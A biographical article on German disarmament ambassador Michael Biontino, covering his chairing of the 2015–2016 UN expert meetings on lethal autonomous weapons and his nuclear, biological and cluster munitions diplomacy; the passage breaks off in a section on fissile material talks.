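# Michael Biontino: German diplomat and disarmament ambassador in Geneva

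## From Tehran to Geneva: his career and the post of disarmament ambassador

Michael Biontino is a retired German diplomat who specialised in arms control and disarmament. From 2013 to 2018 he was Germany's Permanent Representative, or ambassador, to the Conference on Disarmament (CD), the standing forum in Geneva for negotiating disarmament treaties. He is best known for chairing the UN expert meetings in April 2015 and April 2016 on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention.

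### Postings before Geneva

The outline of his earlier career comes from a short profile, the European Leadership Network's *Michael Biontino*. He belongs to the network, a group of former officials and experts on European security, and probably supplied the details himself. The profile lists postings to German missions in Iran during its war with Iraq, Moscow during perestroika and German unification, New York while Germany sat on the UN Security Council, NATO in Brussels during the alliance's enlargement, and Addis Ababa. He also served in the arms control department of the Federal Foreign Office, the German foreign ministry. The profile gives no years or ranks, so it is unclear how senior he was in each post.

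Biontino was in Iran at some point during the Iran-Iraq war, which lasted from September 1980 to August 1988. Perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme, ran from the mid-1980s until the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and East and West Germany united in October 1990. If he saw both from Moscow, as the wording suggests, he was there around 1990.

His New York posting is harder to date, because Germany sat on the Security Council in 1977–78 and 1987–88 (as West Germany), 1995–96, 2003–04, 2011–12 and 2019–20. The last term began after he had left Geneva. If the profile lists his posts in chronological order, New York came after Moscow, which rules out the first two terms. The 2011–12 term would leave almost no room for Brussels and Addis Ababa before the summer of 2013, so 1995–96 and 2003–04 remain. NATO's enlargement doesn't help choose between them, since the alliance admitted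 new members in 1999, 2004 and 2009. The simplest sequence would be New York in the mid-1990s and then Brussels in the run-up to 1999, but nothing else supports it. The chronological order is also an assumption, and without it 1987–88 is possible again.

His time in Addis Ababa is hard to date because no event is linked to it. His work there could have concerned either Ethiopia, whose capital it is, or the African Union, which has its seat in the city. His time in the ministry's arms control department is just as hard to date.

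### Arrival in 2013

Biontino's career is better documented from 2013, because there are records of the CD's meetings. His predecessor as disarmament ambassador, Hellmut Hoffmann, gave a farewell speech to the CD on 25 June 2013, which UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Addressed by Foreign Minister of Iraq, High Representative for Disarmament Affairs* (2013) summarises. By mid-August Hoffmann was ambassador to Albania, according to Top Channel's *New German Ambassador to Tirana* (2013).

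When the CD met again on 30 July, "the German ambassador" took part in the debate, according to *Discussions on an informal working group dealing with a programme of work* (2013) by Reaching Critical Will, a peace group that follows the CD closely. That was probably Biontino, but the account doesn't give his name. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2013* (2013) lists "Ambassador Michael Biontino" as speaking for Germany on 21 October at the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament in New York. He therefore took over between late June and late October 2013, most likely in July. When he left in June 2018, he looked back on "the past five years", which fits.

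### The Conference on Disarmament and its consensus rule

The forum he joined had not produced a treaty since 1996. Maas (2021) recalled in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the Geneva Conference* that a 1978 UN resolution created it. The Permanent Mission of Uganda in Geneva dates its founding to 1979, the year it began to meet, and describes it as the world's only multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament. It has 65 member states.

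The CD reports to the UN General Assembly, which approves its funding, but it is not a subsidiary of the Assembly and is "master of its own procedure". Jarmo Sareva, the CD's deputy secretary-general, explained this to members at the plenary of 30 July 2013 (UN Geneva, 2013). A majority in the Assembly can urge the CD to start negotiating but cannot make it do so.

Members decide by consensus: a decision passes only if no participating state objects. The rule covers treaties, and it also covers the step before them. Each year the CD has to adopt a programme of work, which fixes the subjects it will take up and what it may do about each. The president drafts the programme, and the presidency moves to another country every four weeks. A president who meets an objection soon runs out of time, and the next one starts "from scratch", as Brazil's delegate put it that July. (Germany's own turn in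 the chair had come in August 2012, under Hoffmann, as Fihn (2012), in *Another round of revitalization discussions*, reported. A country waits about ten years for its next turn, so Biontino never presided.)

The members' underlying disagreement was over what to negotiate first. Germany, the United States, France and the Netherlands wanted negotiations on a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT), which would ban the production of material for nuclear weapons. Iran wanted nuclear disarmament itself to have priority. Pakistan opposed a treaty that would stop future production and leave India with its larger existing stock. In 2009 members adopted a programme of work that included FMCT talks, but Pakistan then blocked the decisions needed to carry it out. Angela Kane, the UN's top disarmament official, told the CD in June 2013 that a "my priorities first" approach was immobilising it.

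German diplomats had argued for a work programme long before Biontino arrived. In March 1997 Germany's delegate, Achenbach, told the CD that it was high time to agree on one, and asked for immediate negotiations on fissile material and on a ban on anti-personnel mines; his speech is in FAS's *Fissile Material Production Cutoff Treaty* excerpts (1997). States signed a mine ban that December, but they had negotiated it outside the CD, where no single government could block it. The CD made no progress on fissile material. Germany later reported to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, that it had supported the draft work programmes of 2009, 2012 and 2013. In September 2013 Myanmar's foreign minister spoke of the 17th consecutive year of stalemate, according to Irsten (2013), in *Adoption of the 2013 annual report*.

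In his farewell, Hoffmann said that too many members misused the consensus rule, behaving as if it meant insisting on the outcome they preferred. A president who puts a proposal to the room asks only whether anyone objects, but delegations were answering as if asked whether they could support it. The difference matters because a government can dislike a mandate and withhold its support, yet still let it pass.

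Under these conditions, members could agree on little of substance. In August 2013 they set up an informal working group to draft a programme of work "robust in substance and progressive over time in implementation", wording that all of them could accept because it was open to different readings. According to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Decides to Establish an Informal Working Group* (2013), the American delegate took it to mean a programme with FMCT negotiations, while the Iranian delegate took it to mean one on nuclear disarmament. India agreed reluctantly. Germany's delegate, who is not named in the summary, welcomed the group "wholeheartedly" and expected tangible results very soon. Almost five years later, in the week of Biontino's farewell, a new president of the CD was still looking for a programme of work that members could accept.

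### What the ambassador does

The website of the Permanent Mission of Germany to the Conference on Disarmament (CD) lists two German missions in Geneva, one for the CD and one for the UN and other international organisations. Each has its own Permanent Representative, so the two posts are easy to confuse. Joachim Rücker took up the UN post in July 2014, while Biontino was at the CD (UN Geneva, *New Permanent Representative of Germany Presents Credentials to Acting Director-General of UNOG*, 2014). Antje Leendertse succeeded Rücker in February 2017 (UN Geneva, *New Permanent Representative of Germany Presents Credentials to Director-General of United Nations*, 2017). She had also worked on disarmament, as the German government's disarmament commissioner in Berlin until January 2015.

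Biontino's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (CD) was small. The conference's *Revised List of Participants* (2017) lists five people for Germany: Biontino, his deputy Toralf Pilz, a colonel as military adviser, and two assistants. Australia, China, France, India, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand also had ambassadors accredited specifically to the CD. Many other members, including Austria and Canada, had their general ambassador in Geneva represent them there.

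A disarmament ambassador covers far more than the CD. Peter Beerwerth, one of Biontino's successors, spoke for Germany at the review of the cluster munitions treaty (Beerwerth, 2020, *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Germany to the Conference on Disarmament*). Thomas Göbel, another successor, delivered the national statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee (Göbel, 2022, *General statement of Germany in the general debate*). He later presided over the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and wrote *Mine Ban Convention* (Göbel) in that role. The Dutch ambassador to the CD, interviewed in Netherlands and You's *Meet the ambassador*, also leads the delegation to the committee in New York and looks after various arms treaties in Geneva and elsewhere.

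The arrangement is practical because several of the treaties hold their meetings in Geneva, the same few specialists from each country attend them, and a blocked CD leaves its ambassadors time for other work. Sujata Mehta, India's ambassador, who left Geneva on the same day as Hoffmann, described her years there as "busy and active", despite the forum's reputation for inertia. Biontino's other work included a chairing role in both the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ and toxin weapons but has no inspectorate to enforce it, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area.

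Göbel, who later held Biontino's post, was in charge of part of the same portfolio in Berlin. He ran the Foreign Office division for small arms, landmines and cluster munitions from 2013 to 2016, according to the Permanent Mission of Germany to the Conference on Disarmament's *Ambassador Thomas Göbel* (2023).

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The meetings on autonomous weapons were held under another treaty in the portfolio, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its full title describes the weapons it covers as those that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects" (Germany, 2022).

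States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework treaty. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in five protocols rather than the main text, and they deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins, called a High Contracting Party, must accept at least two of the protocols and may decline the others. The parties can add a protocol, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995, or rewrite one, as they did for mines in 1996. This makes the CCW a natural forum for proposals to regulate a new kind of weapon, because the parties can do so without creating a new treaty.

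They too decide by consensus, which has sometimes prevented agreement, as it has in the CD. In 2011 the parties failed to agree on a protocol about cluster munitions. By then more than a hundred states had already adopted a ban outside that forum, the 2008 convention that Biontino later presided over, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of it. A diplomat who wanted those three to take part had to accept that each of them could block a decision.

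### Departure and successors

Biontino gave his farewell speech to the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in the last week of June 2018 (UN Geneva, *New Tunisian President of Conference on Disarmament*, 2018). He acknowledged some progress, including the subsidiary bodies that the CD had set up earlier that year to discuss its agenda items. He told the members, "All it takes for substantive process is political will by all of us." He thought that a grand new design could not succeed at that moment and that small steps had a better chance. He pointed to Europe after the Cold War as a place where states had gained security with fewer weapons. He had presumably watched some of that history from Moscow and from NATO.

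His diagnosis was gentler than Hoffmann's five years earlier and that of Karin Kneissl, Austria's foreign minister, who spoke at the same session about 20 years of "self-imposed blockage" and wanted an end to readings of consensus that prevented any decision. The two explanations, the consensus rule and a lack of political will, overlap because the rule blocks a decision only when a government chooses to object. But they lead to different remedies, since members can change how they apply the rule, while a lack of political will requires persuading governments. In July 2013 Hoffmann had called for a review of the CD's rules and working methods. UN Geneva's summary of Biontino's 2018 farewell contains no such request.

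Colleagues gave him the customary praise. Australia called Biontino and the departing British ambassador, Matthew Rowland, "lifters" who had volunteered for multiple positions and always shared their experience.

The CD welcomed a new German representative, whom the meeting summary does not name, at its plenary in mid-August 2018 (UN Geneva, 2018). The summary of the previous meeting gives the plenary's date as 14 August (UN Geneva, 2018). The representative was probably Beerwerth, who was ambassador by November 2019, when he gave a speech published in *Protecting Civilians in Urban Warfare* (Beerwerth, 2019). Göbel followed in September 2021. Albrecht von Wittke has been ambassador since 2026, having served in Geneva as deputy from 2006 to 2010 (Permanent Mission of Germany to the Conference on Disarmament, *Ambassador Albrecht von Wittke*, 2026). Between those postings, he ran the Berlin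 division responsible for the CCW and for the treaties on mines and cluster munitions (UNODA, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2022).

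## How he came to chair the UN expert meetings on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2016

The parties to the CCW held three informal meetings of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first, in May 2014 (Wareham, 2014, *Report on Activities*), and Biontino chaired the other two. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted a ban on such weapons. Her reports on the three meetings describe in detail how Biontino worked, but her judgements are those of a campaigner.

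Biontino had a smaller role in May 2014. Simon-Michel asked diplomats from Brazil, Germany, Mali and Sierra Leone to act as "friends of the chair", colleagues who run sessions on the chair's behalf. Biontino ran the technical session, which began late on the first afternoon and continued the next morning. Raja Chatila, a French researcher, described autonomy as four capacities: collecting data through sensors, interpreting the data, deciding and acting. Two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, then debated whether anyone should build autonomous weapons. Arkin argued that robots might one day behave more ethically than soldiers and so save civilian lives, but he too supported a moratorium until states could agree on definitions.

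### The 2014 mandate and his appointment

The talks needed a new mandate each year, which any single party could have blocked under the consensus rule. The parties met on 13 and 14 November 2014, with Ambassador Remigiusz Henczel of Poland presiding. The Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014) describes "stark divisions" among them. Most of the twenty speakers on the subject, including Germany, wanted more informal meetings, according to Reaching Critical Will. Russia doubted that the discussions should continue, and India saw no reason to change the existing mandate. Henczel proposed five days of talks with documentation, and nobody objected, but the parties adopted a text that specified "up to five days" and left out the documentation.

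The mandate, reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, tasked the meeting with discussing "questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It gave no authority to negotiate. The chair, whom the mandate did not name, was to report objectively on the discussions to the parties a year later, "under his or her own responsibility".

Henczel appointed Biontino after consultations, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015). Biontino had run a session of the first meeting and his government supported further talks, but the public record gives no reason for the choice. It doesn't give the date either, though it can't have been later than 14 January 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) wrote to thank him for agreeing to chair. The same letter acknowledges one from him dated 6 January, so he was probably at work by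 that date.

### Preparing the April 2015 meeting

Even without power to negotiate, a chair decides what the sessions are about, who speaks first and what the report says. Biontino consulted governments and others for some months. A few weeks before the meeting he circulated an annotated programme and a "food-for-thought" paper that set out the questions for each session. One question was whether there should be a mechanism to monitor the acquisition of LAWS. He also suggested that governments submit papers on their own policies, and Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan did. Michael Meier, the head of the American delegation, thanked him for the food-for-thought paper in his opening statement (Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*).

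The campaigners had two main requests. They wanted women among the invited experts, because all 18 speakers at the first meeting had been men, and when they met Biontino on 26 January they gave him an eight-page binder of women he might invite. They also wanted every session to address meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep real control over selecting targets and using force.

He largely met the first request. Ten of the 30 experts who spoke in April were women, and only one panel was all male. The programme included five people the campaign had suggested in its letter: Maya Brehm, Bonnie Docherty, Christof Heyns, Sarah Knuckey and Heather Roff. Some might have been included anyway, since Heyns, as a UN special rapporteur, had first brought the subject before the Human Rights Council in 2013. He gave the campaigners less on meaningful human control. The concept was part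 of a session on the characteristics of LAWS, and delegates brought it up all week, but it did not become a heading in every session.

### The meeting of 13 to 17 April 2015

Wareham counted 90 participating countries, while the Arms Control Association's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) gives 88. The ambassadors of Albania, Chile, Finland, Hungary, Sierra Leone, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Switzerland ran the thematic sessions as "friends of the chair". In each session a few experts gave presentations, and then delegates asked questions or read out their governments' views. Biontino himself ran the exchange on the "way ahead", where governments said what they wanted to happen next.

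In UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), he said he had meant to give room "in a balanced way, to all issues pertinent to LAWS" and had proposed a more policy-oriented discussion than the year before. The choice of speakers supports the claim of balance. William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen told the session on international law that existing law was sufficient and states should not adopt a ban. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross answered that there were too many issues to leave to each country's own legal reviews. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, urged delegates to act soon and said that a ban would not hold back useful AI.

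Eighteen states expressed interest in meaningful human control during the opening debate. But France found the concept "too vague", India said its doubts had deepened since 2014, and Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said it was "equally confused" by the term. The Arms Control Association reported that states widely agreed on the importance of controlling autonomous weapons but reached no consensus on how to do it.

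Introducing the debate on the way ahead, Biontino noted from the chair "widespread" calls to focus on transparency, meaning that states would tell each other how they develop and review such weapons. This remark is open to question. Of the ten states that had just spoken in a session on transparency, Belarus, China, India and Russia had called it premature, and Cuba and Sierra Leone had said that states should first know what they were talking about. Transparency was, however, a priority of the German government. Biontino may have been thinking of the whole week, in which Britain, Switzerland and the United States had also supported sharing practice on weapons reviews.

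Before each session he summarised the discussions so far, and he based a draft report of almost 30 pages on these summaries, which he presented on the last afternoon. India, Cuba and the United States were among those who commented. The meeting did not adopt the report, because he had written it in his personal capacity, and it went to the parties as CCW/MSP/2015/3. It reflects his own understanding of what delegations said and does not bind them. He said of the week, "I believe, we have achieved the task set out for us." In a later article for the Carnegie Council, Angela Kane, who had recently left her post as the UN's disarmament chief, called the meeting "clearly productive" and mentioned his wide consultations.

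### A second term with a wider mandate

At the meeting China had asked that the choice of chairs and experts follow geographical rotation. Both chairs so far had been western Europeans. The parties met in November 2015 under Ambassador Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka. They heard Biontino speak as chair of the April meeting and decided to hold a third one in April 2016, again with him as chair. China did not object (Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*). The meeting itself made this decision, whereas in 2014 Henczel had made the appointment after consultations. Again, no reason was stated for the choice.

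The more important change was in the mandate, which allowed the experts to "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the CCW's review conference that December (UNODA). Biontino, who in 2015 had needed only to report what others said, could now try for a text that every delegation would accept.

At least eleven states, including China, had wanted to move straight to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the formal type of working body that had prepared earlier CCW agreements. Russia said this was premature because the talks concerned "virtual technology that does not have any operating models". The campaign was pleased that the talks would continue but said the mandate "lacks ambition" and reflected the CCW's habit of moving slowly and aiming low.

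### April 2016: three drafts and a fourth

Biontino prepared the third meeting much as he had the second. He sent out another food-for-thought paper, and Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland submitted papers of their own. He invited 34 experts. The list of names in *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016) includes 12 women, or 35 per cent of the experts, though the same report later gives the figure as 42 per cent. Colombia and France were newly represented among the eight friends of the chair. Five of the eight were women, including Alice Guitton, Simon-Michel's successor as French ambassador. Meaningful human control was again one item among several, this time in a session on working definitions, where the UNODA programme lists it next to "human judgment".

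The meeting opened on Monday 11 April with 94 countries present. Meier congratulated Biontino on serving again and said the United States was confident he would bring the work to a successful conclusion (Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*). Most states that spoke on the first day supported a GGE, and none spoke against it. Biontino promised draft recommendations early in the week.

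Copies went round the room on Tuesday while campaigners were calling for stronger action. Biontino said every element came from the previous year's discussions or from Monday's. He then held three rounds of informal consultations, on Wednesday evening and over lunch on Thursday and Friday. They took more than four hours and were off the record, so it is not known who asked for which change. Wareham attended the first round and asked states to keep clear language on human control. By Friday Biontino had issued three drafts. He suspended the meeting until 5 p.m. so delegations could talk privately, then returned with a fourth draft, which states accepted.

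Some states accepted the text reluctantly. China said it was not satisfied with the text but could live with it. India agreed to a reference to legal reviews of weapons if the words "in the context of LAWS" followed, and the chair added them. Cuba accepted the text as a compromise. Russia called the recommendations "informal", said they would not prejudge the review conference, and repeated that formal discussions were premature while states still disagreed about what the subject was. All four governments had reservations, but none objected, so the text passed. Hoffmann had complained that members of the Conference on Disarmament no longer made this distinction between disliking a text and blocking it.

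Biontino closed the meeting at about ten to six. Ambassador Tehmina Janjua's Pakistani delegation, which was to preside over the review conference, thanked him and said it hoped for a Group of Governmental Experts. Biontino called the week "an interesting journey with ups and downs" and said that the talks could now concentrate on substance.

The recommendations were cautious. The review conference "may decide to establish" a GGE, open to all states, which would explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". The group should identify the characteristics of LAWS and work out a definition. It should also consider the law, ethics, the risk of an arms race, the spread of the weapons to armed groups and the danger of cyber operations. Many delegations had wanted the group to meet for about six weeks over 2017 and 2018, but a footnote left the length to later consultations.

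The campaign thought this was too little. Wareham called the recommendations "unambitious", said they showed no urgency, and argued that a GGE should produce more than options. She also warned against a long process with a weak result, and pointed out that states had twice gone outside the CCW to get a ban, on anti-personnel mines and on cluster munitions. She was criticising the text more than Biontino, and it is hard to see what stronger text could have passed, since Russia had reservations even about this one.

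### "Appropriate human involvement"

In his closing remarks, Biontino said the meeting had achieved a "rapprochement" between two rival phrases, "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment". The recommendations used a third, "appropriate human involvement", which Wareham found awkward.

The dispute over the phrase "meaningful human control" concerned a ban on autonomous weapons. The campaign held that requiring such control over every individual attack would have the same result as banning weapons that operate without it, as Wareham wrote in 2015. The United States rejected the phrase because it also saw it as a ban, and told the parties in November 2015 that it was "too narrow". It preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", from a 2012 Defense Department directive. The United States said that people exercise this judgment throughout a weapon's development, purchase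 and use, and that the directive neither encourages nor prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. A system that chose its own targets might therefore meet the American standard but not the campaign's.

The compromise kept the American adjective, "appropriate", and replaced both nouns with the vaguer "involvement". A person can be involved in an attack without controlling it. The text is looser still because it affirms the "critical importance" of *views on* appropriate human involvement without saying that the involvement is necessary. Biontino was right that he had found words both camps could accept. But "rapprochement" is generous if it means that their positions had moved, because the United States had repeated its preference that same week and the campaign continued to call for a ban.

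### Germany's position in the same years

Biontino was Germany's ambassador throughout, but he did not speak for Germany as chair. Wareham's report on 2015 sometimes uses "Germany" to mean the chair, for instance when "Germany" takes comments on the draft report. The national statements below came from the German delegation. Wareham and Reaching Critical Will attribute them to Germany without naming a speaker.

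In April 2015 the German delegation said that Germany would not accept a decision over life and death taken solely by an autonomous system "without any possibility for a human intervention", and would therefore neither develop nor acquire lethal autonomous weapons systems. It also doubted that such systems would ever be technically capable of complying with the laws of war. It asked less of other states. It wanted a Group of Governmental Experts that would "discuss and propose transparency measures", and it was ready to help develop a transparency instrument if there was consensus for one.

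That November, Germany was among the states that called meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions necessary. In March 2016 the Federal Foreign Office and the SWP, a Berlin research institute, held a workshop on how to define autonomous weapons. At the April meeting, the German delegation circulated a paper on how the defence ministry uses a permanent steering group to review the legality of new weapons. Germany was not on Wareham's list of the 14 states that then supported a pre-emptive ban.

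Biontino came close to the German delegation's wording from a year earlier once, when he opened the 2016 meeting. He said that views were converging on several points, including that states should not hand lethal force over to machines "without possibility of human intervention". Many states had said similar things, but the possibility of intervening is a lower standard than the control over every individual attack that the campaign demanded.

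### The Group of Governmental Experts and the talks since

Biontino presented his report to a preparatory meeting on 1 September 2016, where a Group of Governmental Experts had widespread support (Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*). The Council of the EU (2016) welcomed the agreement on the recommendations and hoped the parties would endorse them. He presented the report again at the review conference, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 December (Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference*).

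The conference established the GGE, gave it ten days in 2017 and instructed it to adhere to "the agreed recommendations contained in document CCW/CONF.V/2", according to the decision quoted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). That document is Biontino's second report. He was personally responsible for its account of the discussions, but the April meeting had agreed on the recommendations by consensus, and they now became the group's instructions. Ten days was a much slower pace than many delegations had wanted in April. But the talks now had a formal body that reported to the parties, a step Russia had resisted for more than a year.

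Ten years later there is still no treaty. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Russia held up the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties nevertheless failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the attempt ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November after Russian objections. The parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry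 no legal obligations.

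## Nuclear, biological and cluster munitions diplomacy, 2015 to 2018

### The 2015 NPT Review Conference and the run-up to 2020

Ten days after Biontino closed the April 2015 meeting on autonomous weapons, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began a review conference in New York. The treaty commits them to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, and all but five of them have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. About every five years they review the treaty and try to agree by consensus on a final document. They agreed on one in 2010, with a 64-point action plan, but failed in May 2015 because the United States, Britain and Canada would not accept the draft's terms for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

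Biontino "led negotiations for the German delegation", according to his European Leadership Network profile. The public record contains little else about his role. Germany was not among the governments that rejected the text, so the failure is weak evidence of how well he negotiated.

The profile also credits him with the preparatory committees that followed, which prepared for the review then due in 2020. Two of them met during his term, in Vienna in May 2017 and in Geneva in April and May 2018. Reaching Critical Will's list of Vienna papers includes one that Germany and eleven other states submitted on the nuclear test ban treaty. The paper's signatories included Mexico and Nigeria, which wanted a ban on nuclear weapons, and NATO members that did not want one.

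The division was plainer in Geneva, where the United States argued for creating "the conditions for nuclear disarmament", meaning that the security concerns that lead states to keep nuclear weapons should be dealt with first. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that presses for faster disarmament, argued against this in its own paper, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

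### The case against a nuclear ban treaty

By then much of the argument had moved outside the NPT. A series of government conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people had built support for banning them, and in 2016 a UN working group met in Geneva to consider new "legal measures, legal provisions and norms" (UN General Assembly, *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations*, 2016). In *Changing the Landscape* (2016), Burroughs thought that the conferences and the working group had transformed the prospects for disarmament, even though every nuclear-armed state was modernising its arsenal. According to Gandenberger and Acheson's *Reflecting reality* (2016), Germany spoke for a group of states when the working group considered its draft report on 5 August. The final report recommended a conference in 2017 to negotiate a ban.

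Biontino put the opposing case in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 17 October 2016, when he read out a joint statement on behalf of 25 states (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 13th meeting*, 2016). Twenty-two of them belonged to NATO. The other three, Australia, Japan and South Korea, also relied on American nuclear protection.

The 25 said that they too wanted a world without nuclear weapons. They favoured what they called a progressive approach, a sequence of practical steps that the nuclear powers would take part in. This approach had to start from "a hard assessment of the realities" of international security, because states will give up the weapons only when they no longer think they need them. Biontino added that those realities "should not be used as an excuse for inaction", which sets the statement apart from the American position of 2018. Most of the steps were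 already in the 2010 action plan, which he called the "gold standard".

They therefore objected to a ban. Only states without nuclear weapons would negotiate it, and the NPT already barred them from developing any, so a ban would probably repeat existing obligations, cause confusion about which rules applied, and have no way to verify compliance.

The statement did not mention NATO or deterrence, though Germany relied on the alliance's nuclear deterrent and, by most accounts, hosted American nuclear bombs. The point about repetition was weaker for Germany because the treaty adopted in July 2017 forbids its members to host another country's nuclear weapons or to help anyone possess them, while the NPT had not stopped Germany from hosting them. The point was stronger for Guatemala, which already belonged to Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone.

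Guatemala's delegate, Urruela Arenales, supported the ban at the same meeting. She said the NPT's aim was the elimination of nuclear weapons, "not the indefinite preservation of consensus and the status quo". She argued that states without the weapons had kept their commitments under the treaty, while the nuclear powers had not. A ban, she said, would complement the NPT and show that a small group of armed states could not decide alone what happened and when. She conceded that prohibition would not bring immediate elimination, but called it a key part of achieving it.

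Both sides expected the nuclear powers to stay away, at least at first, and they did. The two sides disagreed about whether to wait for them. Two of the main steps in the progressive approach had stalled. The test ban treaty had not entered into force after twenty years, and negotiations on the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) had not begun. Japan, one of the 25, told the same meeting that it saw few prospects for the FMCT in the Conference on Disarmament (CD) and that states should seriously consider other routes. But the ban's supporters could not explain how their treaty would remove warheads from countries that refused to join.

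Ten days later the committee voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to hold the negotiations. Germany voted against the decision and did not take part in the talks. UN Geneva's *New Tunisian President of Conference on Disarmament* (2018) summarises Biontino's last CD session, in June 2018, where members still disagreed about the ban. Kneissl, the Austrian foreign minister, urged them to ratify it and called it fully compatible with the existing treaties. France answered that it might undermine the NPT. Britain's ambassador cited NATO membership as his reason for rejecting it, a reason the 25 had not given. The summary of Biontino's speech that day does not mention the ban.

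### The biological weapons review of 2016

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention also review their treaty every five years, and they were due to do so in Geneva from 7 to 25 November 2016. A preparatory committee met that April and appointed two vice-chairs, Biontino and Boujemâa Delmi of Algeria. By custom, those posts led to others at the conference itself. Delmi would chair the drafting committee, and Biontino would chair the Committee of the Whole, which goes through the treaty article by article, as BWPP's *Preparing for the Eighth Review Conference* (2016) explains. (BWPP is the BioWeapons Prevention Project, whose reporter, Richard Guthrie, wrote daily accounts of these meetings.)

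The parties mainly had to decide what to do between review conferences. They had held annual meetings for more than a decade, and Iran and the United States, for different reasons, both complained that the latest series had produced little. Some delegations wanted the annual meetings to be able to take decisions, while others wanted to leave that power to the review conference. Some wanted to negotiate a legally binding verification system, which others firmly opposed. They came closest to agreement on biology itself, where research was moving fast. In August nobody spoke against a regular review of new science, though delegations differed over whether a small panel of experts or a body open to every government should conduct it.

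Biontino took the chair on the afternoon of 10 August, after the preparatory committee had begun working through the articles of the Biological Weapons Convention, according to CBW Events' *The resumed BWC Preparatory Committee* (2016). His profile lists him as chair of the Committee of the Whole in November.

The conference could not agree on the contents of a new programme and left the question to a meeting in December 2017. BWPP's *The 2018 Meetings of Experts* (2018) reports that expert meetings resumed in August 2018 with a changed structure. Biontino probably had little to do with the conference's failure to agree. At the previous review conference, in 2011, the Committee of the Whole completed two uncontroversial readings in public, while delegates negotiated the final report in private. If the 2016 conference worked the same way, the dispute over the programme took place outside his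 committee.

### President of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2017

The Convention on Cluster Munitions already banned the weapons completely, so Biontino's task as president was to get states to carry out the ban and to bring in new members. He presided over the members' seventh meeting in Geneva from 4 to 6 September 2017, which 393 people attended (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2017). He then handed the presidency to Hernán Estrada Román of Nicaragua.

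His main initiative was the "country coalition", in which an affected state would work with donors and clearance organisations on a plan for its territory, instead of dealing with each separately. He submitted a two-page paper on the idea to the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2017) that July. In a statement to the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2017), the German presidency said it had looked for areas where "Germany could make a difference" and had consulted campaigners, international organisations and governments inside and outside the treaty.

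Germany (2017), speaking in its national capacity, announced a General Assembly resolution on the convention and hoped that more states would vote for the resolution than had joined the convention. The Assembly adopted it that December with 142 votes in favour, when the convention had just over a hundred members.

The meeting condemned all use of cluster munitions, including in Syria and Yemen. Stop Explosive Investments' *7th Meeting of States Parties condemns use of cluster munitions* also reported that South Sudan had announced it would join the convention and that Sri Lanka intended to. Sri Lanka joined the following March and South Sudan in 2023.

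Biontino was thus promoting one ban that the biggest military powers had refused to join, while his government opposed another partly because those powers would refuse to join it. The two positions are more consistent than they look, because many members of the cluster munitions treaty, including Germany, had owned the weapons and had to destroy them, whereas the states most eager for a nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up. Even so, the cluster munitions treaty shows that a ban can attract support well beyond its membership, which is close to what Guatemala had argued.

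### Fissile material and security assurances in the CD

According to his profile, Biontino coordinated Conference on Disarmament meetings on a fissile material cut-off treaty and on negative security assurances from 2016 to 2018. UN records confirm this for 2017 and 2018. The Conference on Disarmament (2016) reported six informal plenary meetings for 2016: four on a programme of work, one on women and disarmament, and one on general challenges. None was on either of his subjects, so he more likely started in 2017.

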